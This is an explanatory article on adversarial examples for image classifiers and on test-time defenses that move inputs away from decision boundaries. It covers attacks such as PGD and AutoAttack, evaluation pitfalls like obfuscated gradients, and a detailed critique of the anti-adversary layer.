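# Defending image classifiers at test time by moving inputs away from decision boundaries

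## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy described the problem in 2013 and 2014, and researchers have been proposing and breaking defenses ever since.

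Most defenses change how the network is trained, but test-time defenses leave the trained network as it is and act when an image arrives. One family of them shifts every incoming image slightly before the network classifies it. The shift is meant to move the image away from the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the top label switches from one class to another, and toward regions where the designers expect clean images to lie. Two methods from around 2021 established this approach. The anti-adversary layer, by Alfarra and colleagues, moves an image so that the network becomes more confident in the class it already predicts. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) introduces hedge defense, which moves the image to raise the network's loss summed over all classes. Later methods apply the idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

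The static model f is the trained network without any such step. If M stands for the movement, the defended classifier is g(x) = f(M(x)), and the change M makes to the image is the defensive perturbation. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack, which is hard to measure accurately. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) measured a robust accuracy of 66.6% for a defended classifier whose designers had reported 79.2% on the same benchmark and with the same limit on the attacker.

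### Logits, softmax and the loss

To the network, an image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and color channel. CIFAR-10, the benchmark behind most results in this field, has images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. From the input x the network computes one score per class. These scores are the logits z_1, …, z_K, and the predicted label is the class with the largest. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

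p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

One can read p_i as the network's confidence in class i. The cross-entropy loss for the true label y is then

CE(x, y) = −log p_y

The loss is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all the probability to the correct class, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. For three classes with logits 5, 3 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, and the loss is 0.13 if the first class is correct. If someone slightly changes the image so that the logits become 3.9, 4.1 and 0, the predicted label changes to the second class and the loss rises to 0.81. The image crossed the decision boundary at the point where the first two logits were equal.

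### The attacker's problem and projected gradient descent

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image, subject to a limit on the size of the change. The usual limit is on the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. With an attack budget of ε_a, the attacker's problem is:

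maximize CE(x′, y) over all valid images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε_a

On CIFAR-10, the attacker is usually allowed to change all 3,072 values in an image, each by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. Some papers instead limit the L2 distance, which is the Euclidean length of the change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caution that no such distance perfectly captures how similar two images look to a person.

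The standard method for this problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, performs gradient ascent on the loss.

1. Start at the original image x, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the network on the current image, compute the loss for the true label, and propagate it back to the input. The resulting gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises.
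3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction, ignoring how large the gradient is and using only its sign.
4. Project back into the allowed set. Any value that has drifted more than ε_a from its original goes back to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back into the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of iterations, then check the label.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

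x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇CE(x(t), y)) )

Using the sign of the gradient suits the L∞ limit because the limit applies to each pixel value separately. If the loss were a linear function of the image, the most effective change would be to shift every value by the full amount allowed, in the direction that helps the attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single such step of size ε_a.

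Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, did the most to establish PGD. They restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, even though the runs ended in different places. They therefore conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would not do much better than PGD. The conjecture depends on the gradients carrying useful information, which some defenses prevent.

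### Adversarial training

The same paper turned the attack into the training method that still dominates the field. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst allowed version of each image:

minimize over θ the average of [ max CE(x′, y) over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε_a ]

The trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed images instead of the originals. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. Each weight update therefore requires seven extra forward and backward passes through the network.

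Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Their larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The gap has persisted. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones. On clean images, the robust models were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same or a closely related architecture. Test-time defenses are appealing partly because they might add robustness without retraining or a further loss of clean accuracy. Most defenses that move inputs away from boundaries are added to an adversarially trained f.

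### Why any attack gives only an upper bound

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 56.1% of the test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Its true robust accuracy, the share of test images for which no allowed change causes an error, was the same each time. A successful attack proves that some allowed change causes an error on that image, but an attack can also fail when such a change exists. Accuracy measured under an attack is therefore at least as high as true robust accuracy, and can be much higher if the attack is weak.

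A lower bound on robust accuracy requires mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label, and such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists one small network that has them. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. However, it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

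Measured robust accuracy rises when a defense removes errors, but it also rises when the errors remain and the defense makes them harder for the attack used in the evaluation to find. Evaluators can only address this by searching harder for errors, using attacks that fail for different reasons.

### Attacks beyond plain PGD

PGD on the cross-entropy loss has a known way of failing. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

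∇CE = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, with the sum over the wrong classes i

If the network is extremely confident in the right class, p_y is almost 1, every other p_i is almost 0, and every term in the gradient is close to zero. The computer then rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any predicted label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model with roughly this problem. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD work again.

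Auto-PGD (APGD) improves on PGD by setting its step size automatically. It starts with a step size of 2ε_a. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss found has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far. The paper that introduced APGD also replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. This loss divides the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it.

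Other attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label. The C&W attack of Carlini and Wagner picks a target class t and minimizes the size of the change plus a weighted penalty,

‖δ‖ + c · max( max z_i − z_t, −κ ), where the inner maximum runs over all classes i other than t

The penalty measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest other logit, and it stops falling once the target leads by κ, the confidence parameter. With κ = 0, the attack can stop as soon as the two logits are equal. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a slight further change to such an example may undo the error. In later evaluations, "C&W" often means a simpler attack that runs PGD on this difference of logits instead of on cross-entropy, as Mądry and colleagues did.

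DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the network as linear around the current image. Under that assumption the L2 distance from an image of class c to the boundary with class k is

|z_k − z_c| / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_c‖

DeepFool steps to the nearest such boundary, recomputes the linear approximation there, and repeats until the label changes. It lengthens the final change by 2% to cross the boundary. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, which uses the same linear approximation but biases each step toward the original image. After every crossing, FAB moves a tenth of the way back to the original and searches again, so that it follows the boundary to a closer point. Rescaling the logits does not affect FAB.

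Square and RayS need no gradients. Square, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, is score-based. It tries random changes and uses the class scores to decide which to keep. RayS, by Chen and Gu, is decision-based and needs only the predicted label. Wu and colleagues point out that both tend to stop at the first success, and that FAB and DeepFool seek small changes by design, so the adversarial examples from all four usually lie just across the decision boundary.

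AutoAttack combines four of these methods with fixed settings: APGD on cross-entropy, APGD on a targeted version of DLR, targeted FAB, and Square with 5,000 queries. The first three run for 100 iterations, the targeted ones against nine wrong classes each. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models, they measured lower robust accuracy than published for all but one, and more than 10 points lower for 13. One model had 89.48% robust accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy and 0% under all four attacks. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. It is still the common measure of robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026), a paper on low-compute adversarial training, reports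 AutoAttack at 8/255 as its main CIFAR-10 result.

### Where the best models stand

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models by their best known robust accuracy at 8/255, which is the AutoAttack figure unless another attack has found more errors. A 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million synthetic images, ranks first with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first in June 2026. An ordinary network without adversarial training has 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy.

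By this measure, newer static models have overtaken those used in the founding papers on moving inputs. The strongest model that Wu and colleagues used, by Gowal and colleagues (2020), ranks thirteenth at 65.87%. The anti-adversary layer's best reported result used a model trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which ranks thirty-third at 60.04%. Better training alone has since gained about 8 points over the first model and 14 over the second.

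The leaderboard also includes models whose upper bound on robust accuracy fell under a different attack. The second-placed entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to Bartoldson's network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, and Bunzel, who relies only on AutoAttack, names it the most robust model. An attack that accounts for the added operation lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, which is below that of Bartoldson's network without the operation.

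Most defenses that move inputs never appear in the RobustBench ranking. Croce and colleagues explain that the benchmark excludes models with zero input gradients, randomized models, and models that run an optimization during inference, because standardized attacks are unreliable on them. To measure how robust these defenses are, evaluators have to find a suitable attack for each one.

### What the attacker knows

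Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. A score-based attacker can submit images and read the class scores, while a decision-based attacker sees only the final label. Some attackers cannot query the model at all and must work on a substitute model. In nearly all of this research, the attacker knows the true label of the image.

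Attacks on a test-time defense also differ in whether the attacker knows about M. An attacker who has every weight of f but does not know that the system moves each image before classifying it will attack f, and the resulting images then reach g. This is a transfer attack, meaning one computed on one model and tried on another. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense. Croce and colleagues assume that the attacker has full white-box access to the defense, including any auxiliary networks, and lacks only the state of the random number generator.

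How much a transfer attack reveals about robustness depends heavily on the network used to compute it. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy against 7-step PGD computed on the network itself, 64.2% when the attack was computed on an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, almost its clean accuracy, when it was computed on a copy with ordinary training. Surviving a transfer attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, but failing one is conclusive evidence of vulnerability, whichever network was used to compute the images.

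AutoAttack can weaken the test further because, by default, it returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the model under attack. If evaluators run it on a robust f and pass the output to g, they are testing g mostly on clean images. SODEF, a defense that adds a layer based on differential equations, had its robust accuracy on the leaderboard lowered from 71.28% to 64.20% after evaluators transferred APGD images from its base model.

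### Obfuscated gradients, BPDA and EoT

A defense has obfuscated gradients when it makes attacks fail by giving them useless gradients or scores but leaves the classifier's errors in place. The rescaled logits above are the simplest case. A famous early case is defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another. It cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks, and showed that high-confidence examples computed on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues traced the apparent success of many other defenses to the same effect and proposed two tools for attacking them.

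The first is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. By the chain rule, the gradient of the defended classifier's loss is the gradient of f's loss at the moved image M(x), multiplied by the transposed matrix of derivatives of M. If M is an optimization with twenty rounds of sign and clipping operations, those derivatives are zero or numerically useless. With BPDA, the attacker runs the real M in the forward pass and replaces it with a simple function, most often the identity, in the backward pass. In effect, the attacker computes M(x′) and moves x′ in the direction that increases f's loss at M(x′). The approximation is reasonable as long as M moves images only slightly and in a fairly regular way. Croce and colleagues warn that it can be weak against procedures with many iterations. In some cases they attacked a version of the defense with fewer steps, or averaged the gradients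 over the intermediate images that M produces.

The second tool, Expectation over Transformation (EoT), handles randomness in the defense. If M starts from a random point, as in hedge defense, the gradient differs from run to run, and a step that helps the attacker in one run may be useless in the next. The attacker therefore computes the gradient several times at the same image and follows the average. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per step when they attack randomized defenses.

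### Two kinds of test-time defense

Croce and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test-time defenses that respond to the individual input. Input purification changes the image and passes it to a fixed model. Model adaptation keeps the image and changes the model's parameters or internal activations while it runs. They call both kinds "adaptive" because the computation depends on the input, which is a different sense of the word from that in "adaptive attack". None of the nine such defenses they tested improved significantly on a good static model.

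They also sort the defenses by their components. All nine use an iterative algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent. Seven use an auxiliary network, such as a generative model of clean images or a detector of attacked ones. Three use randomness, and one uses additional images. The anti-adversary layer and hedge defense are the simplest form of input purification, since both compute the movement from the gradients of f, without a second network or extra data. Their only randomness is in hedge defense's starting point. Because f and its decision boundaries stay fixed, such a defense can correct an error only by moving the image across a boundary.

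## What moving an input can and cannot change

A shift can move an image across a decision boundary only if the boundary is close enough. Computing the exact distance is intractable for deep networks, so researchers estimate it from the logits and their gradients.

### Margin and distance to the boundary

The margin of an image is its highest logit minus its second highest. If c is the predicted class,

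m(x) = z_c(x) − max z_k(x), where the maximum runs over all classes k other than c

The margin is zero on the boundary and positive everywhere else. Dividing it by the norm of its gradient gives the same kind of linear estimate that DeepFool uses:

distance to the boundary ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) derives this for any way of measuring distance. Under the L∞ limit, the norm in the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If every pixel value moves by d in the direction that lowers the margin, the margin falls by roughly d times that sum.

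In a toy example with two pixel values and two classes, one image has a margin of 2, and the gradient of the margin is (30, −10). The estimated distance to the decision boundary is therefore 2/40 = 0.05, or about 13/255. Lowering the first value by 0.05 and raising the second by 0.05 reduces the margin by 1.5 and 0.5, which brings it to zero. An attacker limited to changing each value by 8/255 can't reach the boundary. A second image has a margin of 4 and a gradient of (150, −50), so its estimated distance is 4/200 = 0.02, or about 5/255, and the same attacker can cross the boundary. The network is nevertheless more confident about the second image (98%) than the first (88%).

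With more than two classes, the nearest decision boundary is not always the one between the predicted class and the runner-up. The boundary with a lower-scoring class can be closer if that class's logit rises more steeply as the input moves. A careful estimate of the distance therefore requires dividing the logit gap by the norm of its gradient for every other class and taking the smallest result.

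The estimate is exact only where the logits are linear functions of the image. *Neural Expansion* (2026) gives an exact expression for the distance along a fixed direction, with a remainder in the numerator that accounts for the network's curvature. If that remainder is large compared with the gap between the logits, the estimate is poor. The estimate also fails where gradients vanish, which can happen far from the boundary, according to *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026).

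An actual adversarial example is firmer evidence, since the boundary cannot be farther away than the example. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) ran the FAB attack with no size limit on all 10,000 test images for a range of robustly trained networks, and used the size of each change as the image's distance from the boundary. For each network, it then calculated the share of images that were correctly classified and more than 8/255 from the boundary. On CIFAR-10, this share differed from the network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.3 percentage points on average. Robust accuracy is, in effect, the share of clean images that lie on the correct side of the boundary and farther from it than the attacker can reach.

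### The decision regions of the defended classifier

The defended classifier g(x) = f(M(x)) gives x whatever label f gives to M(x). If R_k is the set of inputs that f assigns to class k, then g assigns to class k the set

{ x : M(x) lies in R_k }

Applying M therefore changes which class some inputs receive, even though f stays the same. The new decision boundary lies wherever a small change in x moves M(x) from one of f's class regions to another. If M is random, as in hedge defense, each input has a probability for each class instead of one fixed label.

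The attacker chooses x before M acts, so robustness depends on the distance from a clean image to the boundary of g. A defense can greatly increase the distance from M(x) to the boundary of f without making g more robust. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, argue that a classifier can become more robust by first moving its inputs far from the decision boundaries. A one-dimensional example shows the problem with this argument. Let f assign positive numbers to class A and negative numbers to class B, and let M push every input 50 units away from zero. A clean input at 1 moves to 51, far from the boundary. But if an attacker changes the 1 to −0.1, M moves it to −50.1, and g labels it B. The attack needed a change of 1.1, the same as without M.

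The same reasoning holds in any number of dimensions. If M never moves a point across a boundary of f, then f and g agree on every input, so they have the same clean accuracy and the same true robust accuracy. An attacker can ignore M, because every adversarial example for f also fools g. Any increase in measured robust accuracy must come from attacks failing to find errors that still exist. The anti-adversary layer is an example, apart from rare crossings that Croce and colleagues attribute to numerical inaccuracy.

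### When the movement crosses a boundary

If M moves some inputs across decision boundaries, as hedge defense does, g and f disagree on those inputs, and robustness can change in either direction. An image benefits only if the nearest input that g mislabels is farther away than the nearest one that f mislabels. To improve robust accuracy at 8/255, the increase must also take that distance past 8/255. Moving the boundary from 3/255 to 5/255 away from an image doesn't help, because a perturbation of 8/255 can still cross it.

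Wu and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which moving an input across the decision boundary helps. The true class is +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, and the attacker may move an input by up to ε. All clean inputs are more than ε away from zero, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. But the trained classifier's boundary is slightly off, at ζ instead of 0, with ζ smaller than ε.

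With ε = 8 and ζ = 3, this classifier labels every clean input correctly, but an attacker can move a clean input from 10 to 2, where the classifier wrongly predicts −1. The defender then shifts the input by 8, in a direction that depends on the slopes of the two classes' scores. In this model the shift always points away from zero, so it returns the input from 2 to 10, where the classifier labels it correctly. The boundary of g is at 0, which is the correct location.

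The shift works because the slopes contain information missing from the predicted labels, which switch at 3 while the slopes still switch at 0. For this to work, Wu and colleagues assume that the true class's score is much flatter than the false class's, which they expect adversarial training to cause. If the true class has the steeper score, the shift reverses and makes predictions worse. For example, the defense would move a clean input at 10 to 2, causing an error without any attack.

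Moving the boundary from 3 to 0 also brings it closer to the other class. Inputs of class −1 start just below −8, so their distance to the boundary shrinks from about 11 to about 8, which is still enough to protect them. In general, whenever g newly assigns an input to one class, it removes that input from another. This does no harm only if the attacker cannot reach that input from any clean image of the class that lost it.

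### Attacks that stop just past the boundary

The main reason to expect moving inputs to help is that many attacks push images barely past the decision boundary. With DeepFool's 2% overshoot, an image that started 5/255 from the boundary ends up only about 0.1/255 beyond it. Images from FAB, Square and RayS usually lie close to the boundary too, so a modest shift could bring them all back. PGD, however, keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, and usually leaves the image deeper inside the wrong region.

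The shift must go in the right direction, though. For an image just past the boundary, the nearest boundary is the one it has just crossed, so moving away from it means moving deeper into the wrong class. A defense that only strengthens the current prediction moves every such image the wrong way. To undo the attack, M needs other information about which side is correct, such as the slopes in the example above or a model of what clean images look like. Wu and colleagues found that even random noise moves some of these images back across the boundary by chance.

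An attacker who knows about M can also go further past the boundary. Suppose M returns to class A every input that is up to 2/255 beyond f's boundary with class B, and take two clean images of class A, one 5/255 and the other 7/255 from that boundary. Attacks that stop just past f's boundary fail on both. An adaptive attacker with a budget of 8/255 still succeeds on the first image, which requires slightly more than 7/255, but fails on the second, which requires more than 9/255, so only the second has become robust. However, a clean image of class B that is 9/255 from f's boundary is only 7/255 from the shifted one, so the attacker can now attack it successfully. If the two classes have equally many images at these distances, true robust accuracy stays the same, while accuracy under the attacks that stop early goes up.

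### Inputs that could belong to either class

Defenses of this kind cannot correct some errors. Wu and colleagues return to their one-dimensional problem and allow clean inputs between −ε and ε. Suppose the classifier receives x′ = ε/2. This could be a clean input of class +1, or an input of class −1 that an attacker moved from −ε/2 by the full budget ε. A classifier that receives only x′ must give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. With ε = 8, hedge defense would move the received 4 to 12. That is the right direction for the clean input, but it takes the attacked one even farther from its original value of −4.

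The same argument applies to images. If two clean images of different classes differ by no more than 2ε_a in every pixel value (16/255 for the usual budget), an attacker can turn either of them into the image halfway between, so no classifier is robust on both. Adding M doesn't help, because M also receives only the halfway image, and g is still a function of the input. Randomness doesn't help either. If g outputs A for the halfway image with probability p, it is right with probability p when the original was A and at most 1 − p when it was B.

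How often these collisions happen depends on the data and the perturbation budget. Wu and colleagues assume that real image tasks have a robust solution, and that networks fail to find it because they generalize imperfectly. Other theorists study problems in which some clean inputs lie so close to another class that every classifier has robust errors. If people can still name the object in nearly every attacked image, then collisions at 8/255 are rare and classifiers have room to improve. The defender still doesn't know whether a given image is clean or attacked, so M has to work for both.

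### Distance, confidence and typicality

An input can be far from the decision boundary, classified with high confidence, or typical of clean data without having the other two properties. Descriptions of these defenses often treat all three as the same goal.

Higher confidence does not always mean greater distance from the decision boundary, because a network can be steep in some places and flat in others, as in the two toy images above. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out that training for a larger margin in the logits need not produce a larger distance in the input if the network varies rapidly near the boundary. Still, margin and distance were strongly correlated, at up to 0.86, in most of the robustly trained networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested. The correlation was weaker for two CIFAR-10 networks, both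 trained with methods that try to enlarge the distance directly. Confidence is therefore a useful proxy for distance on many robust networks, but it has to be checked for each one.

The link between confidence and typicality is weaker. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant within each. Multiplying an input by an ever larger factor eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others keeps growing, and its softmax probability approaches 1. Under a very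 mild condition, this happens for almost every starting input.

The theorem requires an unbounded input space, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so Hein and colleagues also tested valid images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on clean test images and 82.5% on smoothed random noise. They then ran PGD on the noise images to raise the network's confidence, changing each pixel value by up to 0.3. Average confidence rose to 100.0%, and the results still looked like noise. Following the gradient toward higher confidence therefore need not lead toward clean data. The experiment does not predict what a small shift does to a real image, because these images started far from any photograph and a change of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual attack budget. Special training can fix much of this problem. When they trained a network to give low confidence around noise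 images, its confidence on the altered noise fell to 11.2%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

A simple map shows how the three properties can occur separately. A vertical boundary runs down the middle of a sheet of paper. Clean images of class A fill a disc on the left, from 1 to 7 centimeters from the boundary, and clean images of class B fill a matching disc on the right.

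- A point 100 centimeters to the left is far from the boundary, and the network is probably very confident about it, but no clean image is anywhere near.
- A point at the right-hand edge of the A disc is a typical clean image, yet it is only 1 centimeter from the boundary and may get low confidence.
- A point high above both discs and half a centimeter from the boundary can get very high confidence if the network happens to be steep there. It is neither far from the boundary nor typical.

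Moving a point left from the right edge of the A disc brings it closer to the center of the clean images and then out the other side, while its distance from the boundary keeps growing. A defense that rewards distance or confidence can therefore move an image past the center. Rewarding typicality can also fail. If an attacker pushes an image from the edge of the A disc to a point just right of the boundary, the nearest clean images are those of class B. A defense that moves the image toward them can carry it to the middle of the B disc, where the classifier mislabels it with high confidence even though it is far from the boundary and typical of clean data.

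## The anti-adversary layer: raising confidence in the predicted class

An attacker changes an image to lower the network's confidence in the correct class. Alfarra and colleagues' anti-adversary layer does the reverse, changing the image again to raise the network's confidence. The correct class of an incoming image is unknown, so the layer uses the class that f predicts, called the pseudo-label. The pseudo-label is right for most clean images but wrong for every image on which an attack has already succeeded.

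### The algorithm

The layer uses K gradient steps to approximate the shift γ that minimizes CE(x + γ, ŷ), where ŷ is the pseudo-label.

1. Run f on the incoming image x and take the top class as ŷ.
2. Set γ to zero.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for ŷ at x + γ. Change each entry of γ by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers the loss, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Repeat step 3 until it has run K times.
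5. Run f on x + γ and return the resulting scores and label.

Step 3 in one line is

γ(k+1) = γ(k) − α · sign(∇CE(x + γ(k), ŷ))

Apart from the reversed sign and the pseudo-label, the layer's update is PGD without the projection. The defaults are K = 2 and α = 0.15. The first forward pass supplies both the pseudo-label and the first loss, so the layer needs K + 1 forward passes and K backward passes, which is three forward and two backward with the defaults. Croce and colleagues found that inference took eight times as long as with f alone, but their implementation made one unnecessary forward pass.

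With the default settings, two steps of 0.15 can move a pixel value by 0.30, or about 77/255, while the attacker may move it by only 8/255. The published algorithm doesn't limit the total shift or clip the result to the valid range from 0 to 1, so a pixel value of 1 can become 1.3. A person would easily notice such a change, but only the network receives the moved image. The attack budget keeps the attacker from changing what the picture shows. The defender doesn't need that limit, because f only has to label the moved image correctly.

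The anti-adversary layer can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, because a fixed step of 0.15 can overshoot. Alfarra and colleagues argue that every image f classifies correctly stays correct by construction, since the layer only raises confidence in the predicted class, but this argument assumes an exact minimizer. With the default settings, clean accuracy fell by 0.04 percentage points on one CIFAR-10 network and by 0.95 points on a network for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A single step of 0.15 lowered clean accuracy by 0.05 to 0.21 points on all four CIFAR-10 networks they tested, while a single step of 10/255 didn't lower it on any of them. Croce and colleagues likewise found that the rare label changes disappeared with smaller steps.

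### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the input is a single number x, and f's confidence in class A is 1 / (1 + exp(−10x)). The decision boundary is at 0, with class A on the positive side. With the default settings, the layer moves every nonzero input 0.30 farther from the boundary.

| Input x | Confidence of f in A | Moved input | Confidence of g in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 88.1% | 0.50 | 99.3% |
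| 0.14 | 80.2% | 0.44 | 98.8% |
| 0.08 | 69.0% | 0.38 | 97.8% |
| 0.02 | 55.0% | 0.32 | 96.1% |
| −0.04 | 40.1% | −0.34 | 3.2% |
| −0.10 | 26.9% | −0.40 | 1.8% |

The layer moves a clean input of class A from 0.20 to 0.50. The size of the loss gradient falls from 1.19 to 0.067, which makes the signal about eighteen times weaker for an attacker who follows it. But if the attacker has already pushed the input to −0.10, the pseudo-label is B, and the layer moves the input to −0.40. The label stays wrong, and the confidence in it rises from 73% to 98%.

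f and g assign the same label in every row, but their scores behave differently on the way to the boundary. The confidence of f falls gradually from 88% to 50%. The confidence of g stays above 95% up to the boundary and then drops below 5%.

### The theorem on query counts

Alfarra and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, based on a score-based attack called SimBA. In each round, SimBA picks a random direction q, such as a change to a single pixel value. It tries a step of size ε forward and a step of size ε backward, and keeps whichever version gives the highest loss. Alfarra and colleagues show that SimBA is equivalent to a known optimization method that needs no gradients. From the theory of that method, they derive a number of rounds after which the attack should have reached a point where the gradient is smaller than a threshold ρ:

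K_f = (CE_max − CE_start) / ((ρ/n − Lε/2) · ε)

Here n is the number of pixel values, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change from one point to the next. For the defended classifier, they suppose that the defender answers each attack step with a step of size (1 − c)ε, back along the same direction q. This leaves a net step of cε. Putting cε in place of ε gives the number of rounds K_g for the defended classifier, and the ratio of the two is

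G(c) = K_g / K_f = (ρ/n − Lε/2) / ((ρ/n − Lεc/2) · c)

This factor is greater than 1 whenever c is between 0 and 1. If Lε is half of ρ/n, for example, a defender who cancels half of each attack step multiplies the number of queries by 1.7, and one who cancels 90% multiplies it by 7.7. If the defender's step is at least as long as the attacker's, so that c is zero or negative, the theorem implies that SimBA never succeeds.

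The assumption that the attack and the defense use the same direction is inaccurate for the real layer, which has no access to q and moves all pixel values at once. The assumption has some basis, though, because the layer moves every value in the direction that lowers the loss, including whichever value SimBA has just changed.

A more serious problem is that the proof adds the defender's shift to the attacker's image and starts the next round from the sum. In a deployed system, the shift exists only while the system processes one query. The attacker keeps a copy of the image without the shift and continues from there, so the attack advances by the full ε in each round.

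As a result, the attack succeeds in the one-dimensional example. According to the theorem, it never should, because attacker and defender share the only direction and the layer's shift of 0.30 is five times as long as a SimBA step of 0.06. Starting from 0.20, the attacker tries 0.14 and 0.26, reads confidences of 98.8% and 99.6% from g, and keeps 0.14. Three more rounds bring the input to −0.04, where g mislabels it. Fooling f also takes four rounds.

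The proof has other gaps. It assumes that f classifies the image correctly throughout, so it doesn't cover what happens after the input crosses the boundary, when the layer starts pushing in the attacker's direction. It also requires that a backward step lower the loss whenever a forward step raises it, a condition that Alfarra and colleagues state only in the appendix. K_f and K_g are numbers of rounds that suffice to reach a small gradient, so a larger K_g does not prove that an attack on g needs more queries. A small gradient also does not mean that the label is wrong. In the example, the gradient at the clean input is small before the attack on g begins.

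### The original results

The experiments produced much larger gains than the theory justifies. Alfarra and colleagues first tested a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, whose clean accuracy was 93.7%. They attacked 1,000 test images with NES, which queries the model at random points around the image and estimates the gradient from the differences in the scores. With 10,000 queries per image, NES reduced accuracy to 4.8% without the layer and to 72.7% with it. Here α was 0.01, so the layer changed no pixel value by more than 0.02, which is less than the usual attack budget. On 500 images from ImageNet, a much larger dataset of photographs, the layer raised accuracy under NES from 21.0% to 66.0%.

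They compared the layer with small noise defense (SND), which adds slight random noise to each image. Random noise also disturbs the score differences that NES depends on, but it doesn't push the image toward any particular class. On the CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under NES was 25.5% with SND and 47 points higher with the anti-adversary layer. Under Bandits, a query attack that reuses its earlier gradient estimates, accuracy was 84.3% with SND and 86.4% with the layer.

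SND reduced the adversarially trained AWP network's clean accuracy from 88.5% to 70.0% and its accuracy under Square from 66.2% to 59.1%. This result is hard to explain, because SND lowered the ordinary network's clean accuracy by less than one point, and adversarially trained networks usually tolerate random noise better than ordinary ones. It is weak evidence that shifting inputs toward the predicted class works better than shifting them at random.

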